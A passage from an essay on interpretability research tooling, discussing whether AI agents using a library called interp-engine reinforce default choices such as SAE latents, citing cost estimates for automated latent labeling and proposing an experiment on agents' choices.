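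### Whether AI agents deepen the default

Lin expects people to use interp-engine through AI agents, and suggests telling the agents in their prompts to use it. This could strengthen the default, because an agent may choose whatever unit its library makes easiest and its user may never learn that there was a choice. Here the default would favour activations in general over weights, without favouring SAEs in particular. But Lin also writes that AI helped build the engine. If agents can write an adapter or a viewer in an afternoon, missing software will deter fewer people from trying a new unit.

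Neither remark is a measurement, but a 2024 estimate from EleutherAI is firmer evidence that language models have made labels cheaper. It estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Redoing analyses costs more, and the effect of agents on that cost is less certain. If an agent cut the researcher's time on each of the 500 analyses from eight hours to one, the labour cost would fall from $250,000 to about $31,000, as long as an hour was enough to check the agent's work.

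Researchers could more easily test whether agents stick to the default. They could give many agents the same question about a model, name a library in half of the prompts, and compare how often agents in each group choose something other than SAE latents.
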